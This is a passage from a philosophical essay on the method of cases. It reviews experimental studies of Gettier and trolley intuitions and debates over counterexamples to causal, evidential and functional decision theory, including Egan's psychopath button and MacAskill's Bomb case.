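The argument has the same three premises as the XOR blackmail argument against EDT, but its opponents had less to dispute. The definition clearly counts Smith as knowing, and few philosophers wanted to agree that he does. Weatherson suggested, partly in defence of this definition, that a simple and successful theory might be worth keeping even if it conflicts with an intuition, but this remains a minority view.

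Replacing the definition proved much harder. Machery, Stich and colleagues (2015) recount in *Gettier Across Cultures* that philosophers proposed dozens of further conditions, none of which won wide acceptance. Some, including Timothy Williamson, concluded that nobody can analyse knowledge into simpler parts. So the method's most celebrated success was in refuting a theory, and sixty years of further cases have not produced an agreed replacement.

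### The trolley cases

A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers on a track. You can throw a switch that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In a second case, you are on a footbridge above the track and can stop the trolley only by pushing a very large stranger into its path. Judith Jarvis Thomson discussed these two cases in 1976 because people tend to think that they should throw the switch but not push the stranger, although both acts kill one person to save five.

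In their 2020 survey, Bourget and Chalmers found that 63% of philosophers would throw the switch and 13% would not. In the footbridge case, 22% would push and 56% would not. The rest gave some other answer. A theory on which we should always save the most lives matches the majority's verdict in the switch case but not in the footbridge case. But 28% of the philosophers who picked a side on the footbridge would push, so a defender of the theory who rejects the majority's verdict there agrees with a sizeable minority of philosophers.

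Cohnitz points out that Thomson wanted to provoke an explanation of why we react differently to the two cases. He classes cases used this way as puzzles, which don't require a clear verdict, and distinguishes them from counterexamples, which are supposed to change people's minds about a theory. Philosophers can use the same case both ways, and sometimes the same philosopher does both. Nozick presented Newcomb's problem largely as a puzzle, and others later used it as a counterexample to EDT or CDT. People disagree about the answer, which made the case a better puzzle but makes it much less useful as a counterexample.

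### Gettier cases around the world

In 2001, three philosophers reported that Gettier's verdict might not be shared across cultures. They told undergraduates at Rutgers University in New Jersey about Bob, who believes that his friend Jill drives an American car because she has had a Buick for years. Bob doesn't know that someone has stolen the Buick and that Jill now drives a Pontiac, which is also American. The philosophers asked whether Bob really knows that Jill drives an American car or only believes it. Of 66 students with European backgrounds, 49 (74%) said that he only believes it, compared with 10 of 23 East Asian students (43%) and 9 of 23 students with Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi backgrounds (39%).

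If this result were right, a theory of knowledge based on philosophers' intuitions might describe only how one group thinks. But the samples were small, and 10 out of 23 is compatible with a rate anywhere from about a quarter to nearly two-thirds. FORRT's *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the experiment, by Kim and Yuan in 2015. They found no evidence of a cultural difference.

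Stephen Stich, one of the three philosophers, then helped run larger studies that went against his early result. *Gettier Across Cultures* reports a survey of 521 people in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan, each in their own language. The researchers excluded everyone who thought a character's belief was unjustified in any of four stories, and analysed 245 sets of answers. In one story, Paul's wife Mary Jones is late home, and a hospital tells him it has admitted a Mary Jones after a car crash. That patient is a different woman, but his wife has had a heart attack and is in another hospital.

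Most American, Brazilian and Japanese participants said that Paul did not know his wife was in hospital, but about two-thirds of the Bengali-speaking participants in India said that he did. When the researchers also asked whether Paul knew, or felt as if he knew but didn't actually know, majorities in all four countries denied that he knew. Machery and colleagues suggest that the usual Bengali word for "know" can also mean something closer to "believe", and that the second question made the difference clear.

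In *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, Machery, Stich and colleagues put the same story about a man called Paul to 2,838 people at 24 sites, in 17 languages, and analysed 2,230 answers. When people had to choose between saying that Paul knew and saying that he only felt he knew, majorities at 23 of the sites, usually of 70% to 90%, denied that he knew. The exception was a group of 21 Bedouins in Israel, which is too small to show much. When people were simply asked whether Paul knew, however, answers differed reliably from an even split at only 11 sites, and at five of these, including those in France and Italy, most people said that he did.

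The evidence for worldwide agreement therefore relies heavily on the contrast question. A participant who sees "he thought he knew" next to "he did not actually know this" may take the wording as a hint. Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman made a similar complaint about an earlier study.

Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Registered Replication Report*, avoided that problem by comparing versions of each story. Student-led teams in 19 countries and regions recruited 9,440 people and kept 4,826 for the analysis, excluding the others mostly for failing a comprehension question or leaving out information. In the stories, Darrel identifies an animal, Gerald a barn and Emma a diamond. In the plain version, nothing is unusual. In the lucky version, the character happens to pick the one genuine item among convincing lookalikes, and in the false version, the character picks a lookalike.

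| Who said the character knew | Plain version | Lucky version | False version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darrel and the animal | 71% | 60% | 23% |
| Gerald and the barn | 63% | 50% | 20% |
| Emma and the diamond | 35% | 18% | 10% |
| All three stories | 57% | 43% | 18% |

In every story, luck made people less willing to say that the character knew, and the region where they took part made almost no difference. This supports the later studies against the 2001 result, although most of the participants were young and many were students. Cultures agreed with one another much more than individuals did. The choice of story mattered more than luck, the feature that the cases were meant to test, even though the stories were supposed to have the same structure. Switching from the plain version to the lucky one lowered the figures by only 11 to 17 percentage points, while switching from Darrel's story to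 Emma's lowered them by 42 points in the lucky version and 36 in the plain one.

Stich and Edouard Machery do not think the Gettier results settle the wider question. In an exchange with the philosopher Joshua Knobe, described in Daily Nous' *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences*, they listed 90 studies, with more than 75,000 participants, that report differences in philosophical intuitions between demographic groups. We can't use the list to estimate how common such differences are, because it leaves out studies that found none, but it does show that agreement about one kind of case doesn't guarantee agreement about others.

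Twenty research teams in eight countries tested the reliability of experimental philosophy by repeating a representative sample of 40 studies published between 2003 and 2015. About 70% of the results replicated. A single striking experiment on intuitions, such as the one from 2001, therefore deserves to be taken seriously, but there is a substantial chance that it won't replicate.

### Are the cases too unusual to judge?

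Machery draws a sceptical conclusion from the research as a whole. He argues that people judge philosophers' favourite cases badly because the cases are unusual and separate features that normally go together. In ordinary life, for example, pushing someone to his death does far more harm than good, so we have no practice in judging a push that saves five people. Irrelevant influences can then affect our answers more easily.

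Personality is one such influence. In the 24-site study, Machery and colleagues found that conscientious people were less likely to deny that Paul knew. If 80% of the least conscientious people denied it, only about 60% of the most conscientious would. Nobody has explained why either group should be better at recognising knowledge. Machery and colleagues argue that if we have no reason to prefer one group's judgment, we ought to suspend our own.

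In the best-known reply, Williamson denies that philosophers use a special faculty of intuition that experiments could discredit. When we ask whether Smith would know who will get the job, we use the same abilities as when we ask whether a colleague knows that the meeting has moved, or whether we would have caught the train if we had left earlier. People make mistakes when they use these abilities, and correct those mistakes by further thought. A critic who rejects the abilities altogether would also have to give up most of what we believe about everyday life.

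Machery can accept that the abilities are ordinary and still doubt that they work in extraordinary cases. The dispute then depends on how far each case is from ordinary experience. Gettier's verdict is fairly secure by this measure, since hospitals sometimes have two patients with the same name and people sometimes reach a true conclusion from a false premise. The footbridge case is further from most people's experience.

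The results from Hall and colleagues create some trouble for both sides. In the plain version of the Emma case, she correctly identifies a real diamond, yet only 35% of people said she knew what it was, perhaps because they doubted that a shopper could tell. If only unusual cases caused unstable judgments, this one should have been easy. The result suggests, as Williamson holds, that judging philosophers' cases is much like judging other cases. It also suggests that everyday judgments about knowledge depend on details philosophers might never think to control.

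Whether such variation is a threat depends on what a philosopher wants to find out. Cohnitz distinguishes three projects:

- If philosophers are investigating facts that don't depend on anyone's intuitions, and they use intuitions as evidence of those facts, unexplained disagreement is bad news.
- If they think there are no such facts and are only bringing their principles and verdicts into reflective equilibrium, they expected to revise some verdicts anyway.
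- If they are studying the concepts in people's heads, two people who disagree may simply have different concepts.

Machery's advice to suspend judgment applies most strongly to the first project. Many defenders of CDT and EDT are pursuing that project, since they believe there is a fact about which act is rational and that the other side is wrong about it.

### Do philosophers rely on intuitions at all?

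Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch reject the assumption, shared by both sides of this dispute, that philosophers rely on intuitions about cases. They hold that philosophers give arguments for their judgments about cases, and that critics who survey intuitions are attacking something philosophers don't use. Cohnitz largely agrees. In his view, a philosopher describes a case to start from something her opponents already accept, and it doesn't matter whether they accept it by intuition or for some other reason.

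Gettier's paper offers some support for the view that verdicts about cases rest on arguments. Gettier explains why Smith lacks knowledge instead of merely reporting that he seems to. Smith's belief about ten coins is true because of the coins in his own pocket, but he doesn't know how many he has there and bases his belief on a count of the coins in Jones's pocket. If this explanation is what persuaded people, the number of students who share the verdict matters no more than the number who share the conclusion of any other argument.

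But Gettier gives much less explanation in the second case. He says that Brown is in Barcelona "by the sheerest coincidence" and unknown to Smith, and then states that Smith lacks knowledge. Even in the first case, his reason works only if knowledge requires a suitable connection between the evidence for a belief and what makes it true. He doesn't argue for that requirement, and philosophers have been trying to state it correctly ever since. They were surer that Smith lacked knowledge than of any principle that would explain why. So for many readers, the verdict probably supported the principle at least as much as the other way around.

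Relying on arguments also doesn't remove the influences that experimenters have found. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups several moral cases in different orders. Some of the cases concerned the doctrine of the double effect, which says that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. The order affected verdicts in all three groups by similar amounts, and it substantially affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. So if someone follows DiGiovanni's advice and looks for the reasons behind a verdict, the order of the cases may influence how compelling those reasons seem.

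### The expertise defence

Other philosophers accept that they rely on intuitions but say that untrained people's intuitions are irrelevant. Physicists don't ask passers-by to judge their experiments, and a student who has never studied the theory of knowledge may misread a case or answer a different question. Tobia and his co-authors say this defence requires philosophers' intuitions to be both different from other people's and better, meaning less open to influences that have nothing to do with the truth.

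The order effects count against the second requirement. Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tested the reply that philosophers would do better if they took more care. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), they gave philosophers and other academics versions of the trolley cases and made some participants wait and consider other ways of describing the situation. This did not reduce the effects, and the philosophers were no less susceptible than the other academics. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, the pattern held even among those who reported expertise in the subject or already knew the cases, and later work has confirmed it.

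A defender could reply that these are moral cases and that training might work better for judgments about knowledge. The study of 24 sites offers some support for this. Participants also answered three questions that each had a tempting wrong answer, and the odds of denying that Paul knew were two to three times as high for those who got all three right as for those who got none right. So people who think more carefully seem more likely to agree with philosophers about Gettier cases. But earlier studies had found no such effect, and a talent for resisting tempting answers is not philosophical training. To show that the training helps, researchers would have to test philosophers on knowledge cases in different orders and with different surface details.

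### What applies to decision theory

Decision theorists describe their cases more exactly than Gettier or Thomson did. They state the payoffs, and usually anyone can work out what EDT or CDT recommends. This removes many disputes about what a theory implies, but few people doubted that the definition of knowledge that Gettier criticized counted Smith as knowing. The experimental results are about the judgment we compare with the theory's implication, such as what is true of the character or what the agent should do, and the payoff table for Newcomb's problem doesn't settle that judgment.

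Verdicts can depend on how a case is presented even when it gives exact numbers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 study also included a version of a well-known decision problem from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease threatens 600 people, and one has to choose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble. In the original experiment, people were much more likely to choose the certain programme when they read that it would save 200 people than when they read that 400 would die. The two descriptions are equivalent, but philosophers' choices also depended substantially on which one they read. This is a case from decision theory, with stated outcomes and probabilities, so the finding about framing applies there too.

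The finding about order probably applies to Newcomb's problem too, though neither study tested it. A student who first sees the version with an opaque box may take one box, then feel bound to do the same when both boxes are transparent. A student who starts with the transparent version may take both boxes, then feel bound to take both in the opaque version. Most textbooks start with the opaque box. Researchers could easily randomise the order for specialists. If the order changed their answers, people on both sides would have to ask how much of their confidence came from the order in which they learned the cases.

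Decision theorists could also use matched stories, as Hall and colleagues did. Theorists tend to keep one story and vary the payoffs, so it is unclear how much of the verdict depends on features such as Death, a blackmailer or a visitor from another planet. A better test would use several stories with the same payoffs and the same dependence of the prediction on the act, each with a control version in which nobody predicts anything. If people would refuse to pay the blackmailer but would pay the same sum to a doctor in a case with the same structure, their dislike of blackmail would explain the verdict better than a fault in EDT would.

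The broad agreement on Gettier cases does not extend to Newcomb's problem. People say who knows what every day, and others correct them when they get it wrong, so it is not surprising that speakers of many languages react similarly when a belief is true by luck. They have no comparable practice with acts that are strong evidence of a good outcome but do nothing to cause it. Most philosophers of knowledge accept Gettier's verdict, while decision theorists remain divided over Newcomb's problem after a similar length of time. The method of cases relies mainly on an agreed verdict, so its success with Gettier cases can't show that it will succeed where there is no agreement.

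Machery's worry about unusual cases applies more strongly to Newcomb's problem because the problem separates evidence from causation. Williamson's reply is also weaker here than it is for Gettier cases. He relies on our ordinary ability to judge what would happen if things were different, but in Newcomb's problem we reach different answers depending on whether we hold fixed the contents of the box or the predictor's accuracy.

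Cappelen and Deutsch's account fits decision theory better than it fits Gettier's second case. One-boxers and two-boxers both offer arguments that others can examine, so the number of people who share each verdict matters less than it would if the two sides had only their verdicts. Surveys of untrained people therefore can't refute either side, but they can undermine a claim that everyone finds the answer obvious.

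Decision theorists are surely better than untrained people at calculating what a procedure recommends and noticing when a description leaves something out, and other people can check their work on both. There is no comparable check on their judgments about whether one-boxing is rational, and the studies of moral philosophers are a reason not to assume that decision theorists are better at those judgments too.

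## The psychopath button case against causal decision theory

Two-boxers think CDT gives the right answer in Newcomb's problem, so critics of the theory needed a case where even two-boxers would think its answer wrong. The philosopher Andy Egan published the best-known candidate in 2007, developing a suggestion from David Braddon-Mitchell.

Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He thinks the world would be much better without them, and he is fairly sure that he isn't one. But he is also quite confident that only a psychopath would press such a button, and he would much rather live among psychopaths than die. Pressing wouldn't turn him into a psychopath, since he either is one already or isn't. Egan thinks that pressing the button would be irrational for Paul, but that CDT requires it.

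Egan did not want to return to EDT. In *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, an early draft of the article, Egan (2005) explains that he converted to CDT because EDT endorses irrational acts in examples like the smoking lesion, and the correct theory would never do so. He then applied the same test to CDT, decided that it failed too, and wished he had another theory to offer.

### The two calculations

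Suppose that not pressing the button is worth 0 to Paul. Pressing it is worth +10 if he is not a psychopath and −90 if he is. His credence (his degree of confidence) that he is a psychopath is 0.05, and it would rise to 0.95 if he learned that he had pressed.

CDT uses his present credence that he is a psychopath, so pressing is worth 0.05 × (−90) + 0.95 × 10 = +5 and he should press. EDT uses his credence conditional on pressing, so pressing is worth 0.95 × (−90) + 0.05 × 10 = −85 and he should refrain.

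CDT ignores what an act would reveal about the agent. This is harmless in the smoking lesion case, where smoking is better with or without the lesion, but whether Paul is a psychopath changes which act is better for him. Egan sums up the idea behind CDT as "do what you expect will bring about the best results", and Paul expects that if he presses the button, pressing it will kill him. Accepting Egan's complaint therefore doesn't require believing that agents should choose acts for the good news they would bring.

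In Egan's second case, the Murder Lesion, Mary is considering shooting Alfred. A hit is worth +10 to her, a miss −10 and not shooting 0. She thinks she would probably hit him, but she knows that a certain brain lesion causes both murder attempts and bad aim, and that most people who shoot have it. Egan thinks she shouldn't shoot. He admits that some people have no clear intuition about Mary, but says that "pretty much everyone" has one about Paul, and he needs only one counterexample.

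Egan's evidence for this agreement is informal. *Egan and Agents*, which defends a modified version of EDT, mentions informal polls of philosophers with no training in decision theory that strongly supported him, but gives no figures. Pressing the button is also mass murder, so people could be reluctant to do it for reasons that the payoffs leave out.

A version about money, in which nobody is killed, avoids that problem. In *Two Boxing Is Not the Rational Option*, Noonan discusses Egan's case of Newcomb's Firebomb, where the opaque box definitely holds $1 million and a firebomb, and the transparent box holds $1,000. If a nearly infallible predictor foresaw that the agent would take both boxes, he fitted a trigger so that opening the transparent box would burn the million. An agent who is sure enough that she will leave the $1,000 is also sure that there is no trigger, so by CDT's first calculation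 she should take the $1,000. That looks like a mistake too.

### Joyce's reply

James Joyce answered in 2012 that Egan had applied CDT before Paul had used all his evidence. Once Paul sees that pressing looks best, he has evidence that he will press, and therefore evidence that he is a psychopath. Joyce gives much the same answer for Death in Damascus.

The probabilities in the case imply that Paul is nearly certain he won't press the button. His chance of being a psychopath who presses can't exceed his chance of being a psychopath, which is 0.05. Since he is 95% likely to be a psychopath if he presses, his chance of pressing is at most 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%.

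To follow the deliberation, suppose that Paul's credence in being a psychopath is 0.05 when he is sure he will refrain and rises in proportion to *x*, his chance of pressing:

credence = 0.05 + 0.9x

value of pressing, by CDT = 10 − 100 × credence = 5 − 90x

| Paul's chance of pressing | His credence that he is a psychopath | Value of pressing, by CDT |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | +5 |
| 2% | 6.8% | +3.2 |
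| 5.6% | 10% | 0 |
| 20% | 23% | −13 |
| 50% | 50% | −40 |
| 100% | 95% | −85 |

Paul starts in the top row. Pressing looks better than refraining, so he leans towards it a little, and his chance of pressing rises to, say, 2%. Pressing now looks less attractive but still better than refraining, so he leans a little further. When his chance of pressing reaches one in eighteen (about 5.6%), the two acts tie and he has no reason to lean either way. If he overshoots to 20%, pressing is worth −13 and he leans back. The tie is called an equilibrium of his deliberation.

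Paul has to adjust gradually for this to work. If he became certain of doing whatever looked best at each moment, he would alternate between the top and bottom rows forever. In the bottom row, CDT gives pressing the same value that EDT gave it from the start. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, observes that CDT and EDT always agree on the value of an act the agent is certain to perform.

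Joyce's reply explains part of the original verdict. If Paul presses because of the first calculation, he is ignoring evidence he has that bears directly on whether he will survive, and CDT doesn't permit that. But Joyce holds here too that the agent may do either act once they tie, so Paul may press if he has deliberated enough. Egan's verdict was that Paul shouldn't press, and most people who share it probably don't mean that he should deliberate until pressing becomes permissible.

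### Would a ratifiability requirement help?

If Paul is sure he will press, pressing is worth −85, so refraining looks better. If he is sure he will refrain, pressing is worth +5, so pressing looks better. Neither act is ratifiable, because neither still looks best once he is sure he will do it. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, two-boxing is ratifiable under CDT, because an agent who is sure she will take both boxes still thinks she would have $1,000 less if she took one.

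Some defenders of CDT hoped to save it by ruling out acts that are not ratifiable. *Would You Press a Button that Kills All Psychopaths?* (2014), an article in a student philosophy journal, describes how Egan's example defeated the first version of this requirement. That version forbids every unratifiable act, which leaves Paul with no permissible option.

A weaker "lexical" rule ranks every ratifiable act above every unratifiable one, and uses some further standard within each group. Paul's two acts are both unratifiable, so the further standard decides. If it is EDT's, he should refrain, and if it is CDT's first calculation, he should press. The rule also goes wrong where only a poor option is ratifiable. Suppose a reliable predictor has set the value of three options according to which one she foresaw:

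| | She foresaw A | She foresaw B | She foresaw C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 99 | 100 | 0 |
| Choose B | 100 | 99 | 0 |
| Choose C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An agent who is sure of choosing A would prefer B, and vice versa. Only C is ratifiable, so the lexical rule requires it. The agent then gets 1, when she could have been confident of getting 99 by choosing A or B. Choosing either of those seems better, even if she would slightly regret it.

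### Two buttons and a cycle

Ahmed's coin example was also an argument against CDT, but he thinks Egan's cases add nothing new. In *Smokers and psychos* (2010), he argues that if familiar cases like Newcomb's problem don't refute CDT, Egan's don't either. In *Push the Button* (2012), he argues that anyone who says Paul should not press the button must accept that preferences can be circular.

Schwarz sets out the argument with two buttons in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*. Button A is the button from Egan's case. Button B also kills all psychopaths, but pressing it isn't evidence that the agent is a psychopath, and it has a small fee of 1.

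| | Paul is a psychopath | Paul is not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press A | −90 | +10 |
| Press B | −91 | +9 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

If Paul can only press B or do nothing, he should press B. With a credence of 0.05 that he is a psychopath, pressing B is worth 0.05 × (−91) + 0.95 × 9 = +4. If he can only press A or B, his position is like the one in Newcomb's problem. Pressing A is evidence of something terrible, but it is better than pressing B by 1 whether or not he is a psychopath, so a two-boxer has to say that he should press A. If A is better than B and B is better than doing nothing, A should be better than doing nothing. But Egan thinks Paul should do nothing if his only other option is A. Someone who two-boxes and agrees with Egan therefore prefers A to B, B to nothing and nothing to A.

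EDT avoids the circle. It values A at −85 and B at +4, so it ranks B first, doing nothing second and A last.

Ahmed concludes that circular preferences are untenable, so CDT survives Egan's objection. Noonan uses the same form of argument to reach the opposite conclusion. He finds it clear that one shouldn't press Egan's button or take the $1,000 in the Firebomb case, so he infers that two-boxing is wrong. The argument shows at most that one can't combine two-boxing, Egan's verdict and a ranking of acts that carries over from one set of options to another. Ahmed and Noonan both keep the ranking but disagree about which verdict to give up.

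Noonan also points out that a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem can say in advance that taking both boxes will get her more than taking one, whatever the predictor did. An agent facing the Firebomb can't say this, because she would do better to take one box if there is a trigger. Noonan uses this difference to defend Egan's verdict. A two-boxer could equally use it to question the chain of comparisons, since her reason for two-boxing doesn't apply at the end of the chain.

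Schwarz rejects the chain. When Paul has only A and B, CDT leads him to become confident that he will press A and that he is a psychopath. When he has only A and doing nothing, he isn't confident of either. The value of pressing A therefore differs between the two choices, and how A compares with the alternative in one doesn't settle how it compares in the other. Schwarz adds that the choice between A and B is peculiar because the psychopaths will die whichever button Paul presses. Declining to pay a pointless fee could be evidence of psychopathy only if psychopaths tended to follow CDT.

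This breaks the circle without changing CDT, but it conflicts with a principle Noonan relies on, which is that removing an inferior option can't make a remaining option worse. Noonan recognizes that once an agent is convinced she will take the $1,000, she will also change her mind about how the other options compare, but he denies that she loses her original argument as a result. He and Schwarz therefore disagree about whether we may keep the agent's credences fixed while changing her options. Schwarz has the better case, and I think most readers of Joyce would agree, since what a person expects to do surely depends on what she can do.

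### Indecision as an answer

Schwarz holds that the main job of decision theory is to recommend a state of decision or indecision. In nearly every real choice, CDT recommends being decided on one act. In Paul's case it recommends being undecided, because whichever act he resolved on, he would have good reason to do the other. Schwarz puts the right state at 10% inclined to press and 90% inclined to refrain. His figure for pressing is higher than 5.6% because he assumes that only psychopaths press, which makes Paul's credence that he is a psychopath equal to his chance of pressing.

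Ahmed objects that if Paul is indifferent between two acts, he can't be 90% confident of doing one of them unless he is no longer in charge of what he does. Schwarz compares Paul to a donkey between two equally good stacks of hay, which can settle on one and then be confident of eating it while still liking both equally. The comparison shows that confidence and indifference can go together. But unlike the donkey, Paul can't settle completely on one option, refraining, without making the other look better. Schwarz also suggests that Paul may have reduced agency, because he controls only how inclined he is towards each act, and some process below the level of his reasons then selects one.

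In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) thinks that this instability is a real problem for CDT and revises the theory to avoid it. He suggests that if someone is rational, she shouldn't be in a position to predict regret about what she decides. He and David Wallace both let the agent make a "mixed" decision, which assigns a probability to each act. If Paul decides to press with probability 5.6%, both acts look equally good to him afterwards, so he has no reason to change the mixture.

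Plommer argues that this often relies on a miscalculation, which he illustrates with a bet. Two pets, Tom and Tim, are brothers, so they are either both cats or both dogs, with equal probability. A friend proposes that if Tom turns out to be a cat, you bet $100 that Tim is a dog, and if Tom turns out to be a dog, you bet $100 that Tim is a cat. Either bet would be fair by itself, but under this arrangement you always lose. You can't value a plan by averaging the separate values of the acts it might lead to when the act you end up taking is correlated with whether it turns out well.

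The same mistake is possible with Paul's mixture. Pressing and refraining are each worth 0 at the equilibrium, so their average is 0. But suppose the process that selects his act comes out as "press" more often in psychopaths, so that he is still 95% likely to be one if he presses. The mixture is then worth 0.056 × (−85), or about −4.7, and he would do better to refrain. If he uses a random device unrelated to psychopathy, the mixture is worth 0, but pressing is then no longer evidence that he is a psychopath, which is what made the case interesting. Plommer tentatively prefers Joyce's account, on which 5.6% is how likely Paul thinks he is to press, not a mixture he chooses.

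### Two descriptions of Paul

Cantwell (2010), in *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory*, argues that Egan's verdict and CDT's evaluation rest on inconsistent descriptions of the situation. CDT's calculation concerns a man who is confident that he isn't a psychopath, but a man who has decided to press can no longer be confident of that. If Egan's verdict is about the man who has decided to press, it doesn't conflict with CDT's calculation about the confident man.

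But Egan can describe the case with a single man at a single time. Before deciding, Paul has a credence of 0.05 that he is a psychopath and knows that the credence would be 0.95 if he pressed. Those beliefs are consistent, and Paul still has to decide which of them should guide him. Cantwell's distinction explains how two people could talk past each other about Paul, but it doesn't settle what he should do.

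Cantwell concedes that CDT can recommend an act that looks worse as soon as the agent has decided on it. He thinks the problem is manageable if decision theory is about rational decision making and not about rational acts. He also argues that in some cases an agent can bring herself to perform the best act only if she revises her beliefs by "imaging" instead of by conditioning. If Paul conditions on the decision to press, his credence that he is a psychopath rises to 0.95. If he uses imaging, he considers what would be true if he decided to press, and keeps his beliefs about whatever the decision wouldn't affect. His credence then stays at 0.05, and he can press. That makes CDT's advice stable, but it has a serious drawback. Of every hundred people who pressed with Paul's evidence, about 95 would be psychopaths, and they would die despite being 95% confident of surviving.

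Another defence treats the options as intentions, which one can abandon before acting. If Paul intended to press, he would think he was probably a psychopath, and CDT would then recommend dropping the intention. If he foresees this, there is no point in forming it. If he intended to refrain, pressing would also look better, but only by 5. If it is sensible to reconsider an intention when one's life turns out to be at stake, but not for a much smaller gain, Paul will form the intention to refrain and keep to it. Unlike Joyce's reply, this defence recovers the whole verdict, but it relies on a rule about when to reconsider that is not part of CDT.

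Timothy Luke Williamson (not the Timothy Williamson who compared philosophers to scientists who overfit) has also argued that CDT is safe from cases like Paul's. Philosophers who accept that conclusion still disagree about whether Paul may press the button.

### Caution, and a modified EDT

A causal decision theorist could also explain the verdict by Paul's attitude to risk. Jack Spencer and Ian Wells argue that in unstable cases that include a safe option, CDT recommends a risky option when the rational choice is to play safe. Solomon (2025) replies in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated* that CDT does so only for a risk-neutral agent. A causal decision theorist can adopt a risk-averse version of CDT, or can hold that risk aversion is irrational and reject the intuition.

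Suppose Paul is cautious enough to treat a 5% chance of the worst outcome as if it were 15%. Pressing A is then worth 0.15 × (−90) + 0.85 × 10 = −5 even when he is sure he will refrain, so refraining is stable and he has no reason to waver. But at these payoffs, any caution strong enough to make refraining stable would also stop him from pressing button B, which also carries a 5% risk of death and which both sides agreed he should press. Caution therefore doesn't explain why people treat the two buttons differently. MacAskill's suggestion that people hedge between CDT and EDT explains this better, because the theories disagree only about A.

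*Egan and Agents* keeps EDT but restricts it. The agent considers a feature that matters to her and that her act is evidence of but doesn't affect. For each way that feature could be, she asks whether EDT's advice would be reasonable. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is the worse choice whether the money is there or not. The proposal treats EDT as misleading in such cases and has the agent use made-up credences that are the same for each act, which lead her to two-box. In Paul's case, refraining is the better choice if he is a psychopath, so he can follow EDT as usual.

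The result matches both verdicts, as it was designed to. DiGiovanni would ask what justifies the restriction besides the verdicts. The reason given in the proposal is that an agent shouldn't rely on evidence she can know in advance will mislead her. An evidential decision theorist will deny that the evidence in Newcomb's problem is misleading, since one-boxers nearly always find the million.

### Testing the replies against other payoffs

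Before Egan's article, one could present CDT as a formula to apply to whatever credences an agent had. Its defenders now have to say which credences count, how the agent's expectations about her own act affect them, and whether the theory recommends acts or states of mind. This has improved how the theory is stated, but philosophers still disagree about whether it is true, and even those who accept the same figures for Paul disagree about whether he may press the button.

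Joyce's and Schwarz's accounts come close to Egan's verdict in one respect, because Paul ends up very unlikely to press. This depends on the payoffs. With the credences unchanged, the equilibrium moves a long way when the gain and the loss are different:

| Pressing if not a psychopath | Pressing if a psychopath | Chance of pressing at equilibrium | Value of pressing, by EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | −90 | 5.6% | −85 |
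| +10 | −10 | 50% | −9 |
| +90 | −10 | 94% | −5 |

In all three rows, if Paul presses, he is 95% likely to do worse than if he had refrained, and the possible gain is too small to make up for that. Egan's reasoning therefore implies that he shouldn't press in any of them. On the deliberative accounts, Paul should be evenly divided between pressing and refraining in the second row and almost sure to press in the third.

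Researchers could test people's responses to these payoffs with a story about money, such as the Firebomb. If most people rejected the equivalent of pressing in every version, the deliberative accounts would reconcile CDT with the verdict without explaining why people reach it. If people became less sure in the second version and changed sides in the third, that would be good evidence that those accounts explain the verdict. Mary's payoffs in the Murder Lesion are those of the second row, and Egan found less agreement about her than about Paul. This fits the deliberative accounts, but the two stories also differ in other ways. For example, Mary has been practising at a shooting range, which may make it harder to believe that she will miss.

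## The bomb case against functional decision theory

Much of the argument for FDT consists of cases where CDT or EDT seems to recommend something foolish. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, which MacAskill posted in 2019, uses the same method against FDT. In a case called Bomb, CDT and EDT both recommend the option that looks sensible, while FDT recommends the other one.

An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left holds a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to predict her choice, then put a bomb in Left if the prediction was Right and put nothing there otherwise. The predictor also left a note saying that the prediction was Right and that the bomb is therefore in Left. The predictor is wrong only once in a trillion trillion predictions. The agent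 has a happy life, she is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her actions again, so her choice can't earn her a useful reputation.

CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends Left because, if the agent's algorithm returned "Left", it would also have returned "Left" in the simulation, the predictor would have put no bomb in that box, and the agent would have kept her money.

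### The same choice, judged at two times

Suppose that dying this way is as bad for the agent as losing $10 million.

| Expected result | Taking Left | Taking Right |
|---|---|---|
| Judged with the bomb in view | −$10,000,000 | −$100 |
| Judged before the prediction | −$10⁻¹⁷ | −$100 |

The lower row gives the value of a policy of taking each box after reading such a note. Someone whose policy is to take Left meets the bomb only if the predictor makes a mistake, so her expected loss is 10⁻²⁴ × $10,000,000, far less than a trillionth of a dollar. Someone whose policy is to take Right pays $100 almost every time.

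Left is the better policy when judged before the prediction, unless the agent values her life at more than $100 × 10²⁴ = $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times what the world economy produces in a year. She can't easily avoid this result by saying that no sum would compensate her for burning to death, because anyone who drives across town to save $100 accepts a far greater risk of a horrible death.

The predictor's reliability helps both sides of the dispute. If the agent values her life at $10 million, FDT recommends Left only when the predictor errs less than about once in 100,000 predictions, so MacAskill needs a very reliable predictor for FDT to give the shocking answer. But a more reliable predictor also makes it less likely that anyone who would take Left ever sees a bomb.

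### Guaranteed payoffs

MacAskill draws a general objection from the case. Under his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of what each act would bring her should choose the act with the highest payoff. She doesn't need a theory of expected utility to make that choice. If she is certain that there is a bomb in Left, she has to choose between dying and losing $100. FDT recommends taking Left, which would kill her, so it violates the principle.

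One could object that nobody should be completely certain that there is a bomb. MacAskill replies that people can be certain of their evidence, and that a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well. He seems right, since even if the agent thought the note had a 1% chance of being false, taking Left would have an expected cost of $9.9 million.

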